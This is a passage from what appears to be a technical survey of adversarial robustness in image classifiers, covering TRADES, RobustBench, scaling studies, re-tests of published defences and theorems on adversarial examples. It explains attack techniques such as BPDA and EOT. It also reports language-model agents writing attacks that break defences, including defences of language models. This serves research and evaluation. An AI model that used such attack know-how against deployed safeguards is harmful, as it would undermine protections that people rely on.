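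$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}} .$$

They showed with a toy problem that the two parts can conflict. The problem divides the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width $\epsilon$, with labels that alternate between −1 and +1. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no errors on unaltered points. But an attacker who can move a point by $\epsilon$ can always reach the next stripe, so the error rate under attack is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong half the time, and no attack can raise its error rate.

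This example is weaker evidence about images than it looks, because a point that moves into the next stripe does belong to the other class, whereas perturbations in image benchmarks are assumed to be too small to change what a picture shows. If the classes lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart, there is a classifier that makes neither kind of error, although training may not find it.

The training method that came out of this analysis is called TRADES. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives its loss for many labels, which for a single image is

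$$-\log p_y(x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \epsilon} \sum_i p_i(x') \log \frac{p_i(x')}{p_i(x)} .$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the clean image. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the network gives the same probabilities before and after the change. PGD searches for the change that makes this divergence largest. The weight $\beta$ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

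Suppose a network with two labels gives a cat photograph a 90% probability of "cat", and an attack lowers this to 30%. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 1.03, so with $\beta = 5$ nearly all of the loss comes from instability. If the network instead gives "cat" 20% both before and after the attack, it is stable but wrong, so the divergence is zero and the first term is 1.61. The divergence doesn't depend on the true label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images.

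Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 57% on CIFAR-10, but a later evaluation with AutoAttack found 53.1%. Their model's clean accuracy was 84.9%. Compared with the model released by Mądry and colleagues, it was 9 points more accurate under attack and 2 points less accurate on clean images.

### How RobustBench tests models

By 2020 there were thousands of papers on adversarial examples, but the robust accuracies they reported were hard to compare because each group chose its own attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a leaderboard with fixed rules. The $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set of photographs with 100 labels) and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has an $\ell_2$ track with a budget of 0.5. The organisers run AutoAttack on each model instead of relying on the developers' results.

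Croce and colleagues exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models that use randomness when answering, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. This rule could exclude a good defence, but they accept that risk to keep the scores reliable.

AutoAttack also overestimates the robustness of some of the models that the rules allow. One is the network from Xiao's group, on which Square Attack had beaten the gradient attacks. Restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered the network's accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. The original paper had reported 52.4%. RobustBench now flags a model if Square Attack lowers its accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have run. The leaderboard lists both accuracy under AutoAttack and "best known" accuracy, the lowest figure from any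 accepted test.

RobustBench has separate rankings for common corruptions, which are kinds of image damage that occur without an attacker. These rankings use accuracy averaged over types and severities of damage, so they are closer to a probabilistic measure than to a worst-case one.

### What raised the scores

The table uses the best-known figures from RobustBench as of April 2026, for CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Groups led by Gowal, Rebuffi and Zekai Wang trained the middle entries. The last two come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). All the networks are WideResNets; the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width multiplier.

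| Group and year | Network | Added training images | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 34-10 | none | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 34-10 | none | 84.9 | 53.1 |
| Gowal's group, 2020 | 70-16 | none | 85.3 | 57.1 |
| Gowal's group, 2020 | 28-10 | photographs | 89.5 | 62.8 |
| Gowal's group, 2020 | 70-16 | photographs | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| Rebuffi's group, 2021 | 28-10 | 1 million generated | 87.3 | 60.7 |
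| Rebuffi's group, 2021 | 70-16 | 1 million generated | 88.5 | 64.2 |
| Gowal's group, 2021 | 28-10 | 100 million generated | 87.5 | 63.4 |
| Gowal's group, 2021 | 70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| Zekai Wang's group, 2023 | 28-10 | 20 million generated | 92.4 | 67.3 |
| Zekai Wang's group, 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 82-8 | 300 million generated | 93.1 | 71.6 |
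| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7 | 73.7 |

Comparisons within one research group's results are the safest, because less of the training recipe changes. In the 2020 work by Gowal's group, extra photographs raised the 70-16 network's robust accuracy by 8.7 points and its clean accuracy by almost 6. Moving from the 28-10 network to the larger 70-16 network added about 3 points of robust accuracy, both in that work and in the two sets of 2021 results, so extra data helped more than size. One likely reason is that networks overfit badly to attacked training images, a problem studied in later experiments.

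CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but generative models can supply far more, and RobustBench does not count their output as extra data. The quality of these images seems to matter as much as their quantity. The 28-10 network from Zekai Wang's group, trained with 20 million images from newer diffusion models, did 4 points better than the one from Gowal's group, trained with 100 million older images. Other details differed, so the images may not account for the whole gain.

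The basic method has hardly changed. Bartoldson and colleagues still used 10 steps of PGD and the TRADES loss with $\beta = 5$, and averaged the weights over training. They estimate that a training step with such an attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

### Which model is in the lead

Two papers from mid-2026 name different models as the best on this track. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse, a network with 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) ranks first a model by Bartoldson and colleagues with 73.71% robust accuracy.

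The two papers rank by different columns. MeanSparse is an operator that developers insert into a finished network, where it flattens small variations in the internal features around their average. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues with this operator added has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Testers then ran an adaptive attack, one designed for this defence. It keeps the operator when computing the network's scores but replaces it with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's 73.71%. RobustBench ranks by best-known accuracy, so the unmodified network comes first.

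The same thing happened twice more. On another CIFAR-10 network, the operator raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.1% to 72.1%, and the adaptive attack reduced it to 68.9%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 42.7% to 44.8% and then fell to 42.3%, according to RobustBench. The operator therefore seems to hinder AutoAttack without making networks more robust, and 73.71% is the better figure for the current record.

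Wang also reports 76.4% for Bartoldson and colleagues' network with a new final layer. That result comes from a quarter of the test images and 40 attack steps instead of 100, so it does not belong in the same ranking. The original network scored 74.1% under the same lighter test.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary model would achieve. Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench with several ordinary baselines. The first four columns of figures below use baselines from published leaderboards: the best ordinary model, the median of the top ten, the median of all, and the best model available by the year the robust one came out. The fifth column uses an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture, and the sixth uses only exact matches. Each figure is the average difference in clean accuracy between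 the robust models and the baseline, in percentage points.

| Track | Best | Top-ten median | Median | Best by that year | Same or similar architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | −12.0 | −11.8 | −11.4 | −11.9 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | −7.7 | −7.5 | −7.1 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | −29.5 | −27.2 | −24.3 | −29.4 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
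| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | −17.9 | −16.7 | −9.5 | −17.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Leaving out ordinary models marked as using extra data changes these gaps by at most about one point. Bunzel warns that the marking is unreliable, and the highest ordinary accuracy on each track stays the same with or without it.

The exact matches give the closest estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, since the other columns also reflect better architectures and, for some models, pretraining on huge collections of images. Only 41 of the 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 track and 10 of the 38 on CIFAR-100 have exact matches. Their average loss on CIFAR-10 is 7.9 points, the same as in the early experiment by Mądry and colleagues. Even exact matches may understate the loss, because many robust models were trained on extra images that the ordinary models did not have.

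The most robust models lose less clean accuracy than the average robust model. On the main CIFAR-10 track, the ten most robust models have a mean clean accuracy of 93.7%, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. The same gap is 21.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 points on ImageNet, so for practical purposes CIFAR-10 understates the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

Clean and robust accuracy have risen together since 2018, but within a single training method there is still a trade-off between them, which TRADES controls with $\beta$. Combining two networks can reduce this trade-off. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one and reaches 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy. The top-ranked single network reaches 75.2% and 42.7%, so the mixture gains about 8 points on clean images and loses less than 1 point under attack.

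Adversarial training has other side effects. Croce and colleagues found that most $\ell_\infty$-robust models on CIFAR-10 are underconfident. The gap between their confidence and accuracy averaged 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary model. However, robust models, especially those trained for $\ell_2$ budgets, tended to do better on corrupted images. Training against the worst case can therefore help with damage that no attacker chose, but Croce and colleagues point out that a high rank on the benchmark does not guarantee safety in real use.

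### How far more computing power can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 benchmark. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images. Seven generator settings gave images of different quality, measured by how closely their statistics match those of real photographs. Each network saw each generated image only once, with rare exceptions. They then fitted curves to the loss, one of which has the form

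$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E .$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows and the second as $D$ grows, while $E$ is the loss that would remain however large both became. $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality. With one of the best generators, $E$ was 0.56, and the fit predicts 0.48 for perfect images. The formula also predicted the losses for two generator settings that the group had left out of the fit.

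According to the fits, $N$ and $D$ should increase at about the same rate when the images are good. By this standard, the previous record holder, the 70-16 network from Zekai Wang's group, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computing power to train an 82-8 network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and gained almost a percentage point of robust accuracy. Their record model took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train.

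When converted to accuracy, the curves level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Matching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors. That is roughly a billion times the computation used for the record model, so this estimate is a very long extrapolation from one kind of network on one dataset. A better training algorithm or architecture would also change the curve. The prediction is more secure closer to current results, where each further point of robust accuracy will take a lot of computation with present methods.

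### Failures that people share

Because a floor in a fitted curve might only be an artefact of the fit, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 altered test images that their best model got wrong. Three members of the team labelled all of them, rated their confidence as high or low, and then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also labelled the altered images.

On average, the three people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly. If the other 7,371 images were all classified correctly, accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46% for the people, close to the predicted plateau, and 85.31% for GPT-4. Some errors came from the original photographs, which are only 32 pixels across, but each person did at least 21% worse on the altered versions than on the originals.

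The group counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most people made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse now looked like another animal. The other invalid images showed nothing clear.

People no longer classify these 727 images correctly, so the images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, although each is within the 8/255 budget. A norm limits the change in pixel values regardless of what the picture shows. The problem grows as defences improve, because changing a robust network's prediction often requires adding features of another class that people can also see.

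Invalid images account for only 28% of the model's failures. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed them from the test, the model's accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rose to 96.46%. The remaining 17-point gap comes from images that people can generally read and the model cannot. The corrected score may still be too high, because an image removed for an invalid change may also have a valid change within the same budget that fools the model, and the test did not include a search for one.

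The human sample was tiny, and all three testers belonged to the research team, so the proportions are uncertain. If they are roughly right, 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark. A score well above 90% would mean that a network was keeping the original label for pictures that no longer show the original object. Small differences near the top are also hard to interpret. The leading network is 2 points ahead of the next unmodified one, but invalid images account for 7 points of its errors. The stripes in the toy problem of Zhang and colleagues are a fair model of those images after all, because the class changes within the budget. No classifier can keep the old label everywhere within that budget and still agree with what people see.

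## Re-tests of published defences

A re-test targets one defence, whereas RobustBench runs the same attacks on every model. Researchers take a published model with high reported robust accuracy, work out why the original attacks failed, build a new attack around that reason and measure robust accuracy again within the same budget. They call such an attack adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how the defence works and may do anything the threat model allows.

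A re-test can prove that a defence's reported accuracy was too high, but it cannot prove that the defence is sound, which requires a certificate.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a method for compressing networks. In ordinary distillation, a small network learns from the probabilities that a large one gives to every label. If a badly written 7 looks like a 1, the large network might give 60% to "7" and 40% to "1", which tells the small network something about how the digits resemble each other. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size and adds a temperature $T$ to the softmax function:

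$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the labels. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network on the usual labels with a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
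4. Set $T$ back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues showed that, for given scores, a higher $T$ makes the probabilities less sensitive to each pixel. They expected the weights to preserve this low sensitivity once $T$ returned to 1, and their tests seemed to support this. Their attack used gradients to choose up to 112 of a digit's 784 pixels and changed each by a large amount. It reached its target label in 95.89% of attempts on an ordinary MNIST network and 0.45% on one distilled at $T = 100$. On CIFAR-10, distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 87.89% to 5.11%. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also resisted FGSM.

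The derivation is flawed because it holds the scores fixed as $T$ rises, whereas training changes them. Carlini and Wagner found that the second network learns scores about $T$ times larger, which compensates for the division by $T$. The absolute values of its scores summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

Suppose a network at $T = 100$ gives the right label 99.9% and a single rival 0.1%. The gap between their scores must then be about 690. At $T = 1$, the same gap gives the rival a probability of about $10^{-300}$. The smallest positive number that fits in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero, and the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero too. Papernot and colleagues had measured average gradients below $10^{-40}$ on 7,908 of 10,000 test images and took this as a sign of a smoother model. But larger scores also shrink the gradients,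 without moving the decision boundary.

The first re-test, Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), appeared in the same month as the FGSM result. It scaled the scores back down before the softmax and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack reached the target label for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner's later attack never failed under any of the three norms. High-confidence adversarial examples made on an undefended network, without using the distilled network's gradients, also transferred to the distilled network.

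The supposed benefit of a high temperature also disappeared. The older attack's success rate on MNIST had fallen from 91% at $T = 1$ to about 0.5% at $T = 100$, but with the new $\ell_2$ attack, the correlation between temperature and the distance to an adversarial example was −0.05.

Distillation may still have had a small effect. For random target labels, the average $\ell_2$ change needed rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. However, a change of 0.60 on CIFAR-10 is a root-mean-square change of less than three brightness levels per pixel value. Rescaling the scores made L-BFGS work again but not FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

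### Three ways to hide a gradient

To find out how common this kind of failure was, Athalye and colleagues re-tested the nine defences that were presented as robust to white-box attacks, without a proof, and accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them obstructed the gradient, a problem the group calls obfuscated gradients and traces to three causes.

A defence shatters the gradient when it includes a step that can't be differentiated. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 changes nothing, and raising it past 0.7 switches another digit to 1, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces such a step with a smooth one only when computing the gradient.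 Testers later used the same method on MeanSparse. If the defence only cleans up the image before classifying it, the attacker can often compute the gradient as though the cleaning did nothing.

Other defences make random changes to the image or the network each time they run. The gradient from one run may then be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws $t$, using the fact that

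$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] .$$

The remaining cause is the depth of some defences, which run a network in a loop to clean up each image. Back-propagation through so many layers shrinks the gradient almost to nothing or makes it enormous. The attacker can replace the loop with an approximation, as in BPDA, or search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

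The table gives accuracy under attack before and after the re-tests, for defences with comparable figures.

| Defence | Dataset | Main obstacle | Reported (%) | Re-test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered gradient | 50 | 0 |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Shattered gradient | 80 | 30 |
| Rebuilding images from parts | ImageNet | Shattered gradient, randomness | over 60 | 0 |
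| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Depth | 46 | 9 |

The paper that proposed random resizing had dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible". Using EOT, Athalye and colleagues made the classifier give every image the label they chose, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. Their weakest result was on Defense-GAN, which rebuilds each MNIST digit with a generative model, where the attack succeeded on 45% of digits.

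Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the model less robust. The combined model kept 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% in the same study for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, which used adversarial training alone. The combined model did worse because the attack used in its training was too weak to prepare it for a stronger one.

The model of Mądry and colleagues was one of two for which the published claims held up. The other also used a form of adversarial training, but its claimed accuracy was only 16% at about half the perturbation budget. AutoAttack later reduced the measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model below the earlier figure of 47%.

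The original papers often contained signs that their attacks were too weak. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had an accuracy of 80% under a white-box attack but only 67% under adversarial examples transferred from another model. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must have been failing. It is just as suspicious if a single-step gradient attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, if random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss, or if accuracy stays above zero however large the allowed perturbation.

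### Thirteen defences tested with adaptive attacks

Researchers responded by trying adaptive attacks on their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost none did so in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. They then took thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them, mostly with existing tools. All but one of the defence teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

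The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. This is meant to make the output change abruptly as the input changes, so that gradients are useless to an attacker. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the abrupt changes by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each step of their attack, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

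Another defence trained many networks on different yes-or-no questions and combined their answers as an error-correcting code. Its reported accuracy was 57% at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. No competent attack could leave accuracy that high at the larger budget, because an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, and no classifier can then do better than chance, which is 10% here. The implementation took a logarithm, applied softmax and then took another logarithm, which made the gradient numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps, added restarts to the attack, and brought accuracy at the smaller budget below 5%.

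Sometimes the original attack had stopped too early. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already reported that combining weak defences does not produce a strong one. A later defence tried to make an ensemble stronger by training its networks to disagree about the wrong labels. Its reported accuracy was 48% with a perturbation budget of 0.01, against attacks that took only 10 steps. Tramèr and colleagues lowered this to 26% by tripling the step size, to 10% by taking 250 steps, and to 7% by running the attack three times per image. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original. Repeating it on the remaining images lowered accuracy to zero.

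Detectors had a similar weakness. One detector, which had reportedly caught 71.4% of adversarial examples, added noise to each image and rejected the image if the network's scores shifted unusually. The new attack produced images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class and stayed stable under noise, and the detector caught none of them.

Some models kept some robustness after their defence was broken. Mixup inference blends each image with others before classifying it, and raised the reported accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 42.5% to about 57%. The re-test gave 43.9%, so the blending had added almost nothing, but the underlying network was as robust as before. Tramèr and colleagues also caution that another version of a broken technique might work.

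### Ensemble everything everywhere

The same mistakes recurred in 2024. *Ensemble everything everywhere*, by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, proposed a defence that gives the network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. Classifiers attached to several layers then vote on the label. The voting rule, CrossMax, adjusts the scores and takes the third-highest score for each label, so a few fooled layers should not decide the outcome.

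The defence had passed AutoAttack, and attacks on it produced recognisable features of the target class, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan took as a by-product of robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-tested it with a budget of 8/255 in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. From PGD onwards, each row below adds to the attack in the row before it.

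| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Made on a copy that averages the votes | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Further steps and averaging, different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

CrossMax hid the gradient, so the attack worked better on a copy of the model without CrossMax. The figures come from only 100 images per dataset, so they are uncertain by several points, but that can't explain a fall of 50. Many robust models have recognisable features like this one's, but a model can have them without being robust.

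The re-test also had to be corrected because its first version ran several attacks in a row and applied the limit on changes to each attack's starting image instead of to the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that changes could reach 160/255, 20 times the limit, and argued that some robustness remained under the proper limit. The corrected figures above are consistent with that argument, although they are far below the original claims. The re-testers now save the altered images and evaluate them with a separate program.

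### Automating the attacks

Yao et al. (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the work of designing adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody could automate this work, because each defence needed its own attack. Yao et al.'s program searches through combinations of known attack components. It found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 23 defences, and did about as well on the other 13, usually in half the time.

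Language models can also read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested them on researchers' original implementations of defences and on exercises from a teaching course, which re-implement published defences as clearly as possible. Several agents together broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the original implementations. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the original implementations, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%.

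In an earlier version of the study, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 24 exercises and 51 real implementations, and counted an attack as a break if it brought accuracy below half the clean level. The best agent on real code at the time, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 implementations running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, produced a working FGSM attack for 13 and fully broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have.

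Much of the gap between exercises and real code therefore reflects software problems rather than the strength of the defences. A perfect score may also be impossible, because even AutoAttack leaves the model of Mądry and colleagues with just over half of its clean accuracy, which would not count as a break.

These scores are from mid-2025 and probably understate what current models can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with access to a library of earlier methods wrote new attack algorithms for language models that beat more than 30 existing ones. Developers of defences for language models have also repeated the old testing mistakes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes how they reuse fixed lists of known attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), five defences stopped nearly all fixed attacks, but only one of them withstood adaptive attacks.

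### Which defences get re-tested

Re-tests don't give a failure rate for defences in general, because nobody chooses the defences at random. Athalye and colleagues came closest by taking every eligible paper from one conference, but peer reviewers had already selected those papers. Tramèr and colleagues also used accepted papers and chose only one defence for each idea. They made the choice before they knew the results and reported every case, so their thirteen failures out of thirteen are not due to selective reporting. Still, counting each idea once gives little weight to adversarial training, which has dozens of variants and has held up better than any other defence without a proof of robustness.

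A defence can also go untested because its code does not run. For AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues started with 1,652 papers that might describe defences. They found 211 clearly distinct defences with public code, but could reproduce only 46 after a few hours' work on each. Most of the failures came from outdated libraries and missing instructions, so they do not show whether the defences work.

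Publication also affects which re-tests are reported. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers rarely regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attack papers usually collect eight or more breaks that share a lesson. A re-test that breaks nothing is probably even harder to publish. Researchers have shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, but there is no matching count of failed attempts to break a defence.

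## Theorems and certificates

An existence theorem shows that every classifier of a certain kind must have adversarial examples close to most inputs, whereas a re-test evaluates only one defence. A certificate rules out nearby adversarial examples, but only for one classifier and one input.

### Concentration of measure

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved the simplest existence theorem for data on the surface of a sphere with radius 1. On an ordinary globe of that size, about 45% of the surface lies more than 0.1 north of the equator. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, less than one part in seven million does. Mathematicians call this crowding around the equator concentration of measure. The theorem follows in four steps:

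1. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. The other labels then cover at least half.
2. Enlarge the area with the other labels by a distance $\epsilon$ in every direction. By a result called the isoperimetric inequality, it covers at least as much of the sphere as an enlarged hemisphere would. In $n$ dimensions, the part left over is at most $\sqrt{\pi/8}\; e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$ of the sphere.
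3. Only images in the leftover part are safe. Every other image of the class already has a wrong label or can reach one within $\epsilon$.
4. Suppose the class is nowhere more than $V$ times as dense as it would be if it were spread evenly over the sphere. The chance that an image from the class is safe is then at most $V$ times the leftover part.

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $V = 1{,}000$, at most about one image in 7,000 is safe. The proof does not depend on the shape of the decision boundary, so it applies to any classifier, even one that makes no errors on clean images.

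Pixel values lie in a cube instead, each between 0 and 1. There the chance that an image of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an $\ell_2$ distance of $\epsilon$ is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi \epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

where $U$ is the highest density of the class, which equals 1 if the class fills the cube evenly. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, corrected the exponent to the one shown here. For an evenly spread class and $\epsilon = 1$, the bound is 99.3%, although opposite corners of the CIFAR-10 cube are 55 apart.

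The cube theorem is weak for $\ell_\infty$ budgets. For example, if a classifier's answer depends only on whether the first pixel value is above 0.5, an attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can change that answer on only about 6% of images drawn uniformly from the cube, however many pixels they have.

### Why the theorem does not apply to photographs

Images drawn uniformly from the cube would look like static. Neighbouring pixels in photographs have similar values, so each class occupies a tiny part of the cube, where its density is extremely high.

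Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how small a volume the images of each class occupy. They fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most, and wrote the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. For 64-by-64 photographs of 30 kinds of food, $\lambda$ averaged 1.53. When images are packed that densely, the theorem gives a useful bound only if the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds about $\lambda/\pi = 0.49$, a typical change of 70% of the full brightness range. Their attacks needed a mean squared change of only 0.0003 to succeed on 90% of the images that the most robust food classifier had labelled correctly.

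The box is a rough estimate, because the group had only 500 original photographs per class and had to make 60 altered copies of each to compute a volume. However, $\lambda$ would have to be around 0.001 for the theorem to explain these attacks, and even a very large error in the estimate would not account for the difference.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that robustness requires this kind of crowding. If a classifier resists all changes of length $\epsilon$ on nearly all images, then for at least one class, nearly all images lie more than $\epsilon$ inside the region the classifier assigns to that class. In high dimensions, a thin outer layer holds almost all of a region's volume, so nearly all of the class must fit into the tiny volume that remains. For example, shrinking a ball's radius by 10% in 3,072 dimensions leaves less than $10^{-140}$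 of its volume.

Pal and colleagues showed that a robust classifier exists if the crowded classes are also well separated. Crowding alone is not enough, because two classes could crowd into the same place. In one of their examples on the sphere, one class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the surface. Nearly all of the second class is then about a quarter of the way round the sphere from that point, which leaves plenty of room for a boundary between the classes. The proof gives no general method for finding the classifier, and nobody has a practical way to measure the separation between classes of photographs.

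### Whether higher resolution makes attacks easier

Shafahi and colleagues also enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels. They proved that the $\ell_2$ change needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of $b$, so the change per pixel stays the same. Tanay and Griffin had seen the same pattern in linear classifiers on enlarged digits. Ordinary neural networks did become easier to attack on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained ones behaved as the theorem predicts. A CIFAR-10 network was also much easier to attack than one for 56-by-56 digits, although the images have nearly the same number of values. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the variety of the images matters more than their size.

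Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this on real photographs, which gain detail at higher resolution. They trained 192 networks on three image sets at sizes from 64 to 400 pixels a side, using four architectures and four training or defence methods. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change needed for a 90% attack success rate fell by a factor of 6 to more than 20 between the smallest and largest images.

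High dimension alone does not make this fall inevitable. A network could average each 4-by-4 block of a 256-by-256 photograph and classify the 64-by-64 result. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker would need at least as large a change as against the small-image classifier. A likelier explanation is that networks learn to use fine detail, which raises their clean accuracy but gives an attacker more detail to manipulate.

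### Targeted attacks in high dimensions

The theorems above concern attacks that can produce any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the argument to attacks that aim for one particular label. They again assume a limit on each class's density, and they also assume that every label covers at least a fixed share $V_0$ of the cube, regardless of the number of pixels.

The target label may cover much less than half of the cube, so the four-step argument does not apply to it directly. Enlarging its region by

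$$\epsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

makes it cover at least half, and from there the usual argument works. If ten labels have equal shares, $\epsilon_0$ is 0.86, and if the smallest share is one in a thousand, it is 1.48. This extra distance does not depend on the number of pixels. For a given mean squared change, the total length of the change grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so the relative cost of choosing the label shrinks towards zero.

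The density assumption fails here for the same reason as before. The assumption about shares is also uncertain for trained networks, because almost all of the cube consists of images of random noise, unlike the training data, and nothing in training makes a network divide them evenly among the labels.

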